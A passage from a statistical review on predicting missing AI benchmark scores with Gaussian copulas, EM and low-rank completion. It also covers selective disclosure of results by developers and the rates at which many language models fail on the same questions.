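In a second simulation, Christoffersen and colleagues increased the number of rows from 512 to 65,536. The error of their own fit halved each time the number of rows quadrupled, as theory predicts for an unbiased method. The approximation's error stopped falling, or fell very slowly, which suggests a bias that more data cannot remove. That bias comes from how the approximation handles categories and ties, so it should matter little for benchmarks on which nearly all models have different scores.

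On six real data sets with 30% of the values removed, the two fits differed noticeably only on the largest two, which had 2,053 and 4,406 rows. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that the approximation pulls the correlations towards zero, which adds bias but reduces noise. In small samples, these effects may cancel out for single fills. Like deliberate shrinkage, the approximation would still make joint failures look too rare.

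Their largest real data set, which records visits to doctors, also shows that a good algorithm for fitting the model can achieve little when the columns are weakly related. The root mean squared error on the continuous columns was 0.984 with one fit and 0.987 with the other. They had scaled these columns to a standard deviation of 1, so filling every gap with the column's mean would have done about as well.

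Ding and Song compared EM with multiple imputation on simulated tables of 200 rows and three very skewed columns linked by a Gaussian copula. With half the values missing, multiple imputation underestimated the rank correlations by 21 to 23%, while EM's bias was below 2%. Hot-deck imputation, which copies a value from a similar row, had almost as little bias as EM, but its estimates varied more from sample to sample.

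This comparison is weak evidence about EM and multiple imputation in general, because the imputation software assumed normally distributed columns while the EM method allowed for skewed ones. Multiple imputation based on a Gaussian copula would not have needed that assumption. Ding and Song report that the two approaches perform similarly when the correlation matrix is unrestricted.

EM did better when it was given the correct correlation structure, which nobody knows in advance for a score table. In another simulation, only 10% of the rows had values in both the second and third columns. The true correlation between neighbouring columns was 0.5, and EM was given the constraint that the correlation between the first and third columns was the square of the correlation between neighbours. EM estimated the neighbouring correlation as 0.495, compared with 0.441 for multiple imputation and 0.418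 for the hot deck, and its standard error was about half of theirs.

Ding and Song describe the gaps in that simulation as missing at random, but their printed rule depends on the hidden values. In one half of the sample, it removes 81% of the second column's above-average values and only 9% of the below-average ones. The known values in that half would then average 0.52 standard deviations too low, and the complete first column, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the second, could correct only part of this bias. The reported errors are 0.09 for multiple imputation and 0.01 for EM, so the simulation probably used the first column's values in the rule instead. The simulation is therefore not evidence that EM works when results are withheld.

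Kertel and Pauly come closest to testing what a joint capability profile requires, because they compared whole joint distributions instead of individual filled-in values. In their simulations, estimating the columns' distributions and correlations together matched the true joint distribution more closely than existing methods did, and adding expert knowledge helped further. But they used at most three columns, so we don't know from their results how the method would behave with 133 benchmarks and about 20 scores on each.

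### When only good results are published

Suppose 100 models take a safety test and score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and developers publish only the scores above the median. The table then contains the scores from 51 to 100, whose median is 75.5. If a model's other results give no information about its missing score, the copula fills the cell with 75.5. The missing scores average 25.5, so the filled values are 50 points too high on average.

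Related benchmarks help surprisingly little. Suppose, as in the earlier leaderboard example, that the safety test has a correlation of 0.8 with another benchmark on which all scores are public, and that a model with no published safety score has a normal score of −1 on that benchmark. Given the correct correlation, the copula places the model at the 21st percentile of the safety test, which is about 61 among the published scores. The median true safety score of unpublished models with the same score on the other benchmark is about 19. Every fill is too high, because no fill can be lower than 51 and no unpublished score is above 50.

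Methods that correct for scores missing at random do not solve this problem, because whether a score is published here depends on the score itself. Only 9% of the models with a normal score of −1 on the other benchmark have a published safety result. Those models have an average normal score of 0.28 on the safety test, compared with −0.91 for the other 91%.

Selection also lowers the correlation of the underlying normal scores, from 0.8 among all models to 0.63 among those with published safety results.

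We would not see any of this in a deletion test. If we hide some of the published scores at random and fill them in, the filled-in scores come from the same upper half as the hidden ones, and they are too high about as often as too low.

The effect on joint failures is worse. Suppose a model fails the safety test if it scores 10 or less, and fails the other benchmark if it ranks in the bottom tenth. If the correlation is 0.8, then 5.6% of models fail both. The estimate from the published scores is zero, even if we fill in the missing scores with random draws from the published ones, because no published score is 10 or less.

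Real selection is probably less strict. If developers published every above-median result and half of the others, the median published score would be at the 62.5th percentile. Filled-in scores would still be too high on average, but some low scores would remain in the table as examples of failure.

### Adding outside knowledge

*Gaussian Copula Models for Nonignorable Missing Data Using Auxiliary Marginal Quantiles* combines the outside percentiles mentioned earlier with a model of the gaps. Each column gets a companion variable that records whether a value is missing, which depends on whether a hidden normal variable crosses a threshold. The correlation between the hidden variable and the column's normal score describes how strongly low or high values tend to go missing. The outside percentiles determine where published scores can fall on the normal scale. If we know a benchmark's true median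 is 50, a published score of 60 must have a normal score above zero, even if it is the lowest score in the table. The theorem requires only the lowest and highest possible values and one percentile in between to recover the correlations.

The simulations drew the columns and companion variables jointly from a Gaussian copula, as the theorem assumes, with 5, 10 or 20 columns and 25% or 50% of the values missing. They compared the method with Hoff's rank-based approach, which received the same companion variables but no outside percentiles. With 1,000 or 5,000 rows, Hoff's approach gave clearly biased correlations even though it modelled the gaps, while the method removed the bias when given only the limits and the median.

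With 200 rows, random error was so large that there was no obvious difference between the methods. This is discouraging for score tables, which have fewer than 200 models. Outside percentiles would still correct the distribution used to convert normal scores back to benchmark scores, and errors in that distribution are the larger problem in the example above.

A further experiment used real records of about 165,000 schoolchildren. The researchers repeatedly sampled 5,000 children and deleted about 40% of the values of a neighbourhood deprivation index, with low values more likely to be deleted. The copula method was given the index's limits and true median, and it reproduced the original distribution, including its two peaks. Its 95% intervals for the effects of deprivation on test scores had close to the right coverage. A standard form of multiple imputation, which was not given the median,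 filled the gaps with values resembling the observed ones, and its intervals had much lower coverage. The copula method had an advantage because the deletion rule was similar to the one it assumes.

The study's main application used data that already had missing values. North Carolina requires lead tests for children at high risk of exposure, and 35% of about 170,000 children had no measurement. The measured children averaged 2.79 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, which is above the 75th percentile of about 2 for all children in national figures.

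After the researchers supplied that percentile, the model estimated a correlation of about −0.92 between a child's lead level and the tendency for that level to be missing. The estimated harm to the weakest pupils' mathematics scores increased by nearly two standard errors, and the new estimate changed little when the researchers treated a lead level of 2 as the 70th or 80th percentile instead. Because the true effect is unknown, this result shows how much the estimate depends on the assumption about missing values, but it doesn't show that the new estimate is right.

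In the safety-test example, knowing the true median would let the copula place the models with unreported scores in the lower half. For a model with a normal score of −1 on the other benchmark, the median prediction would fall from 61 to the 19th percentile. But converting that percentile into a score requires the lower half of the distribution, which is missing from the published results. The median and the minimum possible score leave a wide range of possible values. A second percentile from an outside source, such as the 10th, would be much more useful for estimating failures.

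The method can also go wrong if the decision to publish a score depends on a combination of results. A developer might publish a poor safety score for a weak model, where it attracts little attention, but withhold the same score for a very capable one. The method cannot represent this because it adds up the influence of each score separately. When no reliable percentiles exist, researchers can try several plausible values and report how much the answers change.

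### Selective disclosure in AI evaluation

The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that some developers could test several variants and retract results they did not want to publish.

Publishing only the best variant's score inflates a score that is present in the table, whereas an unreported benchmark result leaves a gap. The unreleased variants usually have no row in the table, so their results do not appear as missing cells. If 27 variants were equally good and their ratings differed only by chance, the highest rating would be about two standard errors above the true value on average. If the variants differed in quality, part of the highest-rated variant's advantage would be real,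 provided that the developer released that variant.

Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick quoted a Chatbot Arena rating for an "experimental chat version", which was not the model that people could download. If that rating is entered in the released model's row of a score table, a copula would treat it as a genuine result and use it to predict the model's other scores.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.1, also in April 2025, is a milder case. OpenAI reported 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified but left out 23 of the 500 problems because they would not run on its systems. The score table therefore has no gap for this result, but the table of outcomes on individual problems has 23. OpenAI disclosed the omission and said that counting all 23 as failures would lower the score to 52.1%. This lets readers bound the bias, which they cannot do when a whole result is missing.

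Missing safety reports resemble the worked example more closely. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which it usually publishes safety evaluations, and said the model was not at the frontier. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card several weeks later. Such decisions leave safety cells empty, at least for a while. But OpenAI's stated reason was the type of model, not its results, and a delay is not evidence of a bad score.

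These cases show that developers have opportunities and incentives to select results. None of them establishes that a developer ran a standard benchmark, got a poor result and left the cell empty for that reason, and they can't be used to estimate how often low scores go missing. Withheld results leave little public trace, so a lack of documented cases is weak evidence that the practice is rare.

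An independent evaluator could measure the bias by running a benchmark on models whose developers had not reported a score on it, then comparing the results with fills made beforehand. If the errors in the fills have a standard deviation of 8 points, about 32 models would be enough to detect an average overestimate of 4 points, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The evaluator would have to choose the models without regard to their expected results, and would need access to models that their developers no longer offer.

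## Predicting hidden scores in real benchmark tables

A limited search found no published study that uses EM to fit a Gaussian copula to a score table. The most similar copula work on AI results, by Takayama and Shimizu, deals with individual questions. The nearest test is Smola's study of eleven score tables, which uses EM on six of them but fits a plain Gaussian distribution instead of a copula.

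### How a plain Gaussian differs from a copula

Smola subtracts each benchmark's mean from its scores, divides by the standard deviation, and treats the results as multivariate normal. A copula would instead convert the scores to normal scores. Both methods then predict a missing score with the same conditional-mean formula.

The earlier example with five invented models shows the effect of the conversion. A sixth model scored 62 on benchmark A, and the copula's median prediction for its score on benchmark B was 1.8. The plain Gaussian's prediction is similar, at 0.5, but its 90% range runs from −22 to 23, with 49% of the probability on scores below zero. Smola clips each prediction to the benchmark's possible range, which keeps the prediction valid but doesn't correct the distribution around it. A plain Gaussian can therefore predict individual scores well but still be useless for estimating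 the chance of a very low score.

Smola's version of EM also re-estimates each benchmark's mean, which the copula algorithm described earlier holds at zero. This helps keep the correlations accurate when only strong models have scores on a hard benchmark. But the prediction step measures every score from the average of the known scores, not from the re-estimated mean, so it can still predict scores that are too high for untested models.

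### Data, splits and measure

The tables range from the complete MMLU table to BenchPress, the earlier and smaller version of the public score table, which has 34% of its cells filled. Smola randomly divided each table's models into ten groups and predicted each group's scores using correlations estimated from the other nine. He did this for five different divisions, giving 50 splits.

For a held-out model, the method uses only its scores on a few selected benchmarks, and predicts its other known scores. In an incomplete table, the model may have scores on only some of the selected benchmarks, and Smola skips it if it has none. The measure of accuracy is

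$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(z-\hat z)^2}{\sum z^2},$$

where *z* is a hidden standardized score, $\hat z$ is its prediction and the sums cover all hidden scores of all held-out models. A value of 1 means perfect prediction. A value of 0 means that the predictions were no better than the training models' average on each benchmark, and a negative value means that they were worse.

Smola compares several rules for choosing the benchmarks. *Facility location* finds each benchmark's highest correlation with any selected benchmark, counting negative correlations as zero, and tries to make the sum of these as large as possible. *Explained variance* maximizes the share of all benchmarks' variance that the selected ones jointly explain, according to the estimated correlations. Both rules add one benchmark at a time. These are the average values of R² with five selected benchmarks:

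| Score table | Correlations estimated from | Facility location | Explained variance | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | Pairs | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.890 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 1 | Pairs | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.813 |
| MMLU subjects, HELM | Pairs | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.740 |
| MTEB, March 2026 | EM | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.744 |
| MTEB, October 2026 | EM | 0.764 | 0.752 | 0.710 |
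| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | Pairs | 0.736 | 0.738 | 0.643 |
| HELM Lite | Pairs | 0.719 | 0.727 | 0.669 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | EM | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.563 |
| HELM Classic | EM | 0.541 | 0.352 | 0.418 |
| Epoch AI's benchmark data | EM | 0.475 | 0.458 | 0.306 |
| BenchPress | EM | 0.053 | −0.085 | 0.120 |

With facility location, the root mean squared error on MTEB was about 48% of the error from always predicting the average. It was about 62% on the pooled leaderboards, 72% on Epoch AI's data and 97% on BenchPress. The method works well on dense tables from a single leaderboard but fails on BenchPress, the table that most resembles the public record of frontier models. No selection rule did significantly better than random choice on BenchPress.

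### Implied and actual accuracy

A fitted correlation matrix implies how accurate its predictions should be. For the five benchmarks selected by explained variance on BenchPress, the implied R² was 0.756 and the actual R² was −0.085. On MMLU, the implied R² was 0.921 and the actual R² was 0.920.

On BenchPress, 0.185 of the gap arose because held-out models often lacked scores on some of the selected benchmarks. Smola attributes most of the rest to errors in the estimated correlations. The gap on the pooled leaderboards was much smaller, at 0.116, and missing scores on the selected benchmarks explained nearly all of it.

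A copula fitted to BenchPress would have the same problem because its conditional variances also come from an estimated correlation matrix. After allowing for the missing selected scores, the fitted Gaussian implies an average squared error of 0.43 on the standardized scale, but the actual figure was about 1.09. If the errors were normal, a nominal 90% interval would contain only about 70% of the hidden scores.

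Smola also varied how the correlations were estimated. These are the results on BenchPress with five benchmarks:

| Estimator | Facility location | Explained variance | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EM | 0.053 | −0.085 | 0.120 |
| EM, stopped earlier | 0.210 | 0.147 | 0.150 |
| EM, run for longer | −0.137 | −0.159 | 0.083 |
| EM, correlations shrunk by 30% | 0.153 | 0.182 | 0.195 |
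| Pairwise correlations | 0.291 | 0.301 | 0.230 |

The pattern fits Zhao and Udell's warning that running EM for too long can overfit. Pairwise correlations tend to contradict each other, but they gave the highest values after Smola repaired the matrix to make it valid. None of the changes for facility location was statistically significant, so these results are weak evidence for any particular estimator. They show, however, that a setting as minor as the stopping rule can determine whether the predictions are better or worse than the average.

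On the pooled leaderboards, none of the sixteen settings that Smola tried made a significant difference for facility location. On MMLU, where the correlations were already accurate, shrinking them by 30% reduced R² from 0.919 to 0.882.

### Few training models, new families and later releases

Smola repeated the test with only a tenth of the models for training. In another test, each family of related models, such as all Llama or all Claude models, was held out in turn. Here are the results for facility location with five benchmarks:

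| Score table | Standard test | A tenth of the models | Unseen family |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.919 | 0.918 | 0.899 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.726 |
| MTEB, March 2026 | 0.767 | 0.642 | 0.621 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.137 | 0.663 |
| Epoch AI's benchmark data | 0.475 | 0.214 | 0.369 |
| BenchPress | 0.053 | 0.095 | 0.053 |

A tenth of the MMLU table still has about 545 models, which is plenty for 57 subjects. A tenth of the pooled table has only about 12 models for 114 benchmarks, which is too few to keep most of the predictive power.

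The effect of testing on model families absent from the training data varied by benchmark table. The largest drop in R² was on HELM Lite, from 0.719 to 0.382. On MTEB, R² ranged from 0.318 for one developer's models to 0.868 for another's. The method selected almost the same benchmarks with and without each MTEB family, so the drop there came from differences between the new models and the training models. The small drop on MMLU is probably an underestimate, because fine-tuned models whose names didn't reveal their family stayed in the training data.

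New kinds of benchmark are also hard to predict. Smola removed all benchmarks from one source leaderboard at a time and predicted them using five benchmarks selected from the other leaderboards. On the pooled table, R² for the removed group was only 0.284, and selecting the five at random did equally well.

On Epoch AI's data, Smola estimated the correlations from models released before July 2024 and predicted the scores of models released afterwards. Facility location had an R² of 0.882, compared with 0.365 for random splits of the same size. But this R² compares the method's errors with those from always predicting the old models' average, and the new models scored far above that average, which inflates R². Suppose scores are standardized on the old models, and the new models have a mean of two and a standard deviation of one. Predicting two for every new model would give an R² of 0.8 without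 distinguishing between any of them.

Measuring errors relative to the new models' own average removes this advantage. With a cutoff of January 2025, facility location's R² on Epoch AI's data fell from 0.635 to −0.963, and no method scored above zero. On HELM Lite, its R² fell from 0.718 to 0.371, which was 0.311 below the corresponding R² for random splits. On the October 2026 version of MTEB, it fell from 0.734 to 0.515. The correlations learned from old models helped distinguish the new text-embedding models in MTEB, but not the new models in Epoch AI's data.

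### Would converting the scores help?

The results are mixed on whether converting each benchmark's scores, as a copula does, would improve predictions. Smola refitted the Gaussian to logit-transformed scores, which have no floor or ceiling. R² fell from 0.614 to 0.486 for facility location on the pooled leaderboards. It also fell on MTEB and BenchPress, and stayed level on MMLU.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the opposite with a different prediction method and measure. In their validation tests, their preferred method had a median error of 5.95 points with unconverted scores, 5.39 with scores converted to percentiles and 5.20 with the logit. Converting scores to percentiles is also the first step of the copula's conversion.

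Different accuracy measures may explain part of the disagreement. R² depends heavily on the largest misses, whose size does not affect a median error. Converting a prediction back from another scale also gives a median, whereas the mean minimizes expected squared error. A copula might therefore reduce the typical error by about a tenth, as percentiles did for Zeng and Papailiopoulos, but have little effect on the large errors or make them worse.

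Smola also tested two standard forms of low-rank matrix completion, a more flexible approach that fills a table by assuming a few factors explain the scores. Neither beat the plain Gaussian on MMLU, MTEB or the pooled leaderboards. One raised R² on BenchPress from 0.053 to 0.179, but the difference was not significant.

### Low-rank completion of public scores

The method of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, also called BenchPress, had a much smaller typical error on the larger table of public scores. It converts percentage scores with the logit, standardizes each benchmark and predicts

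$$\hat x_{mb}=\text{overall level}+\text{model offset}+\text{benchmark offset}+u_m\cdot v_b,$$

where $u_m$ and $v_b$ each contain two numbers, one per factor. The method alternates between fitting the *u*'s with the *v*'s fixed and fitting the *v*'s with the *u*'s fixed, with a penalty on large values. It averages the results from ten random starts and converts them back to scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores. The median error was 4.63 points, compared with about 10 points from predicting each benchmark's average. On the August 2026 table, the median error was 4.43 points.

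This is consistent with Smola's result. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a larger table and left each model about 15 known scores on average, while Smola revealed at most five and held out the rest of the model's row. A set of predictions with a median error of 4.63 points can also still include some very large errors. The 90% prediction intervals were about 27 points wide, whereas about 23 points would have been enough if all the errors followed a single normal distribution with the same median size.

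Predictions also improve as more of a benchmark's scores are known. For each of 23 well-covered benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos revealed between 5 and 20 scores and predicted ten others. The 80% interval narrowed from 32 points with 5 known scores to 23 points with 20, and the median error fell from 5.8 to 4.7. Benchmarks in the May 2026 table have 20 known scores on average, but some have as few as 8.

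They also predicted scores for 27 models using only models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores. The reported median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These figures overstate the improvement because they count each revealed score as an error of zero. Grok 3 Beta has 21 known scores, so with ten revealed, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 real ones, 0.5 points. The three models with the most known scores, which this affects least, had errors of 4.2 to 5.7 points with ten revealed.

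Low-scoring models were significantly harder to predict than high-scoring ones. A method tuned to reduce the typical error may therefore be least reliable for the models most likely to fail on several benchmarks. However, Zeng and Papailiopoulos could identify many of the reliable predictions in advance by training a second model to estimate each prediction's error from the amount of supporting data and the disagreement between prediction methods. The median error was 1.83 points among the fifth of predictions that this second model rated most reliable.

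High correlations between benchmarks can be misleading in sparse tables. Of 132 benchmarks, 127 had a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with some other benchmark, but a correlation could be based on as few as five shared models. If two unrelated benchmarks with normally distributed scores share five models, their correlation will be at least that strong about 7% of the time. A benchmark compared with a hundred unrelated ones would therefore match about seven by chance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give the example of GDPval, which rates professional work, and WideSearch, a web-search test, whose correlation of 0.99 is based on five frontier models.

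Information from outside the table can improve predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores from five similar models' results. Its median error was 3.50 points when the prompt included the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 when it did not. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5 had seen some of the hidden scores in training.

### MatrixFormer

*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* introduces MatrixFormer, a neural network trained to fill gaps in tables using more than a million artificial examples. These range from tables with a few underlying factors to tables with more complex structure, and their gaps may be random or depend on the missing values. MatrixFormer fills a new table by processing the known cells once, without further training.

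Its developers tested it on four of Smola's tables, with 15 known benchmarks selected by a different rule. Its R² was higher than that of kernel ridge regression (a flexible form of regression) on BenchPress and the pooled leaderboards, but lower on MMLU and MTEB. Training on many artificial tables therefore seems to help most when the real table has too little data to estimate its structure.

MatrixFormer's results on twelve ordinary data tables are relevant to withheld AI scores, although the tables contain no AI scores themselves. Its standardized error was 0.69 when cells were missing completely at random and 1.54 when their own values affected whether they were missing. It had the lowest error of the nine methods in both cases, but it did much worse in the second case even though it had been trained on such gaps.

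Unlike the low-rank method, MatrixFormer predicts a full probability distribution for each missing cell. Its developers use only the mean of each distribution and leave testing the distributions to future work.

### One capability number per model

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number. Zhu describes the work behind it, in which Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. In a typical model of this kind, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

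$$s_{mb}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ determines how steeply scores rise with capability. Known scores on any benchmarks provide an estimate of $C_m$, which then predicts the others. This can connect old and new benchmarks that share no models, provided that other benchmarks link them.

This simplicity limits how well the single-factor model can represent joint capability profiles. It assumes that, apart from noise, every benchmark ranks the AI models in the same order. In the equivalent Gaussian copula, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their correlations with the single factor. If two coding benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.8 with general capability, the correlation between them is therefore 0.64. A shared coding skill could raise the true correlation to 0.8.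 An AI model's chance of being in the bottom tenth on both benchmarks would then be 5.6%, compared with 4.2% under the single-factor model.

Zhu's August 2026 study tested whether a single factor is enough to describe AI models' scores on twelve benchmarks. Three standard criteria all supported a single factor. The four economic benchmarks, which represent paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools, did not form a separate factor.

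However, three factors predicted hidden scores better than one when Zhu used linear methods, which were the most accurate. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, summarized by either one factor or three. Using three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, or about 4% of a benchmark's variance, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. It also improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks. Methods based on decision trees did better with one factor.

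Additional factors therefore help only slightly in Zhu's data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors gave the best predictions in their table. The first resembles general capability, and all 133 benchmarks load on it with the same sign. The second separates coding and long-context benchmarks from competition mathematics and web search.

### Benchmarks that rise together over time

The correlation that comes from pooling old and new models, which Epoch AI warns about, can be large even between benchmarks that measure unrelated skills. Suppose two benchmarks have correlations *a* and *b* with release date, and a correlation $r_w$ with each other after the effect of date is removed. Their correlation across all models is

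$$r=ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;r_w.$$

If each benchmark's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with release date, the correlation between the benchmarks across all models is 0.49 even if $r_w$ is zero. If models released at the same time tend to be good at one skill or the other but not both, so that $r_w$ is −0.3, the overall correlation is still 0.34. If $r_w$ is 0.5, it is about 0.75.

These numbers are realistic. In Zhu's data, release date has a correlation of about 0.71 with the first factor. Zhu then subtracted from each benchmark the part that release date predicts, and repeated the factor analysis. The first of three factors now explained 59.6% of the benchmarks' common variance, down from 74.5%. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 percentage points and reports the 14.9-point drop as a narrow failure of that prediction.

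Zhu also cites earlier work by Kearns on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where removing the part of each score predicted by model scale reduced the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. A substantial general factor remained in both cases. Zhu points out that some of what the adjustment removes is real progress, because newer models are more capable.

Whether to remove the effect of date depends on the question. The correlation across all models is useful for filling an old model's missing score on an old benchmark, because the model's known scores partly indicate its age. The date-adjusted correlation is more appropriate for estimating the chance that a new model will be among the worst of its contemporaries on two benchmarks. In the example with an $r_w$ of 0.5, a Gaussian copula gives a 3.2% chance of being in the bottom tenth on both benchmarks, whereas the overall correlation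 of 0.75 would give 5.1%.

The meaning of failure also changes when a table covers several years, because the bottom tenth on most benchmarks then consists largely of old and small models. A copula fitted to such a table can estimate the probability of joint failure accurately, but that probability may mainly reflect how often a model is old. Ding and Song's regression could separate out the effect of age, but estimating it for every benchmark requires even more data.

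### Single-cell errors and joint probabilities

All these prediction tests compare one hidden score at a time with its prediction. They do not measure whether errors on different benchmarks occur together, which determines the chance of joint failure. For example, the fitted Gaussian gives a covariance matrix for the prediction errors, but Smola's expected R² depends only on the diagonal of that matrix, which contains the error variances. The covariances between errors can take any valid values without changing the expected R². MatrixFormer's cell-by-cell distributions do not specify how the missing scores vary together either.

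A joint test would hide two scores from the same model, calculate the probability that both fall below chosen cutoffs, and compare the average probability with how often both do. The May 2026 table has enough data for this test, since its 84 models, with 31 known scores each, provide about 39,000 pairs. But these pairs are far from independent. A single model with 31 very low scores would contribute 465 pairs in which both scores fall below their cutoffs. The margin of error should therefore come from resampling whole models, or whole families of models, instead of individual pairs.

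## Joint failures counted in language-model results

The evidence on joint failures among language models comes from outcome tables, where each row is a question and each column is an AI model, so the failure rates do not apply to score tables. The test of the Gaussian copula still applies, because in both kinds of table a copula fitted to pairs of columns is used to predict the joint behavior of a whole group of columns. Only outcome tables have enough rows to check that prediction.

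However, the pools below contain up to 500 models, while someone worried about a new model may care about three or four benchmarks, and a copula's errors tend to grow with the number of models or benchmarks being modeled jointly. A common shock in an outcome table could also come from a question that no model can answer or one with a wrong answer key, whereas in a score table it would have to come from something that ruins one model's results on every benchmark at once, as faulty evaluation software might.

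### Fitting a copula to right-or-wrong answers

The method that Takayama and Shimizu used to correlate questions, with hidden normal variables and thresholds, also works for correlating models. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, count model *j*'s answer as wrong when its hidden variable falls below $\tau_j=\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon_j)$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is the share of questions the model gets wrong. For each pair of models, they then find the tetrachoric correlation from the share of questions both get wrong:

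$$\Phi_2(\tau_i,\tau_j;\rho_{ij})=\text{share of questions that both models miss}.$$

Here $\Phi_2$ is the joint distribution function of two standard normal variables.

Suppose two models each miss 23% of the questions, with 14.9% of all questions missed by both. If their failures were independent, they would both miss 5.3%. In a Gaussian copula, the 23% miss rate puts each model's failure threshold at −0.74 on the standard normal scale, and a correlation of 0.78 gives the 14.9% joint failure rate.

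The all-wrong rate is the probability that every hidden variable is below its threshold. If all pairs have the same correlation ρ, it is

$$\beta=\int\phi(u)\prod_{j=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_j-\sqrt{\rho}\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)du.$$

Here *u*, the shared normal factor described earlier, measures how easy a question is for all the models. With 67 models like the two in the example, the result is 2.1%. If each pair of models has its own correlation, we have to simulate the hidden variables instead.

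Models can have correlated failures because some questions are harder than others. *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) simulated eight models whose errors were independent given a question's difficulty. Their failures still had an average correlation of 0.152 across all questions, which fell to 0.0008 after adjustment for difficulty. A positive correlation is therefore not evidence that models share training data or a design flaw.

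### Seventeen questions that 67 models missed

Chen tested 67 chat models from 21 providers in June 2026, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small models that run on a laptop. The main benchmark was MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems without multiple-choice options. All 67 models answered 330 of the problems, and all were wrong on 17 of them. Therefore, a system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or by choosing the best model for each question, could not score above 94.8% on these 330 problems. The best single model scored 83.6%.

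Chen compared the observed all-wrong rate with three copulas fitted to the pairs:

| | All-wrong rate | Questions out of 330 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 5.2% | 17 |
| Gaussian copula, one common correlation of 0.78 | 2.1% | 7 |
| Gaussian copula, separate correlation for each pair | 2.3% | 8 |
| Clayton copula, tail-dependence coefficient 0.69 | 2.6% | 9 |

The 95% interval for the observed rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, above all three predictions. The predictions are uncertain too, because the correlations are estimated from the same 330 questions. Allowing for both sources of error, Chen estimates that the observed rate is 2.5 times the one-correlation prediction, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4.

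The second Gaussian prediction is less reliable than it looks because Chen estimated each of the 2,211 correlations separately, and the estimates were mutually inconsistent, as pairwise correlations in a score table often are. The correlation matrix had 26 negative eigenvalues out of 67, so many weighted combinations of the hidden variables would have negative variances, which is impossible. Replacing it with the nearest valid matrix lowered the average correlation from 0.78 to 0.74.

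That reduction matters for 67 models because, in the one-correlation formula, lowering the correlation from 0.78 to 0.74 reduces the predicted all-wrong rate from 2.1% to 1.4%. If the full matrix is equally sensitive, restoring the lost correlation would raise the predicted rate from 2.3% to about 3.3%, which is inside the interval for the observed rate. Chen acknowledges that the repair probably exaggerates the gap between the predicted and observed rates. Fitting a valid matrix directly, as EM does, would be a fairer test of the Gaussian copula.

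### Larger pools and other benchmarks

The gap between observed and predicted rates grows with the number of models in the pool. Chen drew 60 random subsets of the models at each of several sizes and refitted the one-correlation copula. The two rates are equal by construction for two models, and the ratio between them rose steadily to a median of 2.5 for the full pool of 67. Chen also gives a range of 2.1 to 2.7 at that size, but the range cannot reflect which models were chosen, because the only subset of 67 models is the full pool.

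The table below gives the results on other questions. The last column is the observed rate divided by the rate predicted by a Gaussian copula with one tetrachoric correlation.

| Questions | Models | Missed by all | All-wrong rate (95% interval) | Observed ÷ predicted (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1) | 2.5 (1.7–3.4) |
| MATH-Hard | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3) | 8.3 (4.5–16) |
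| Programming contests | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6) | 3.1 (1.5–6.2) |
| GPQA Diamond, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0) | not given |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (up to about 3) | not applicable |

MATH-Hard contains only problems at the highest of the MATH collection's five difficulty levels. Its ratio of 8.3 is large because the models' average correlation there is lower, at 0.69, which reduces the predicted rate of joint failure to about 0.5%. Chen notes that the ratio would be 3.3 with MATH-500's correlation of 0.78, and therefore does not treat joint failure as worse on MATH-Hard. This is reasonable for comparing the two benchmarks, but anyone using a Gaussian copula on MATH-Hard would have to use its own correlation, and would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of about eight.

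The programming result depends on only five all-wrong problems. The Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for each pair predicts about three, so it underestimates the rate by a factor of 1.7. If its predicted rate were correct, five or more would still occur by chance about one time in six.

### How the wrong correlation produced a 32-fold gap

In an earlier version of the analysis, Chen found that the Gaussian copula underestimated the all-wrong rate on MATH-500 by a factor of 32. Nearly all of the underestimate came from a calibration error, which Chen describes and corrects. Chen had coded each answer as 0 or 1, computed Pearson correlations between the models, and used those as the correlations of the hidden normal variables.

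The two models in the earlier example show the difference. Each misses 23% of the questions and both miss 14.9%, so their Pearson correlation is

$$\frac{0.149-0.23^2}{0.23\times0.77}=0.54,$$

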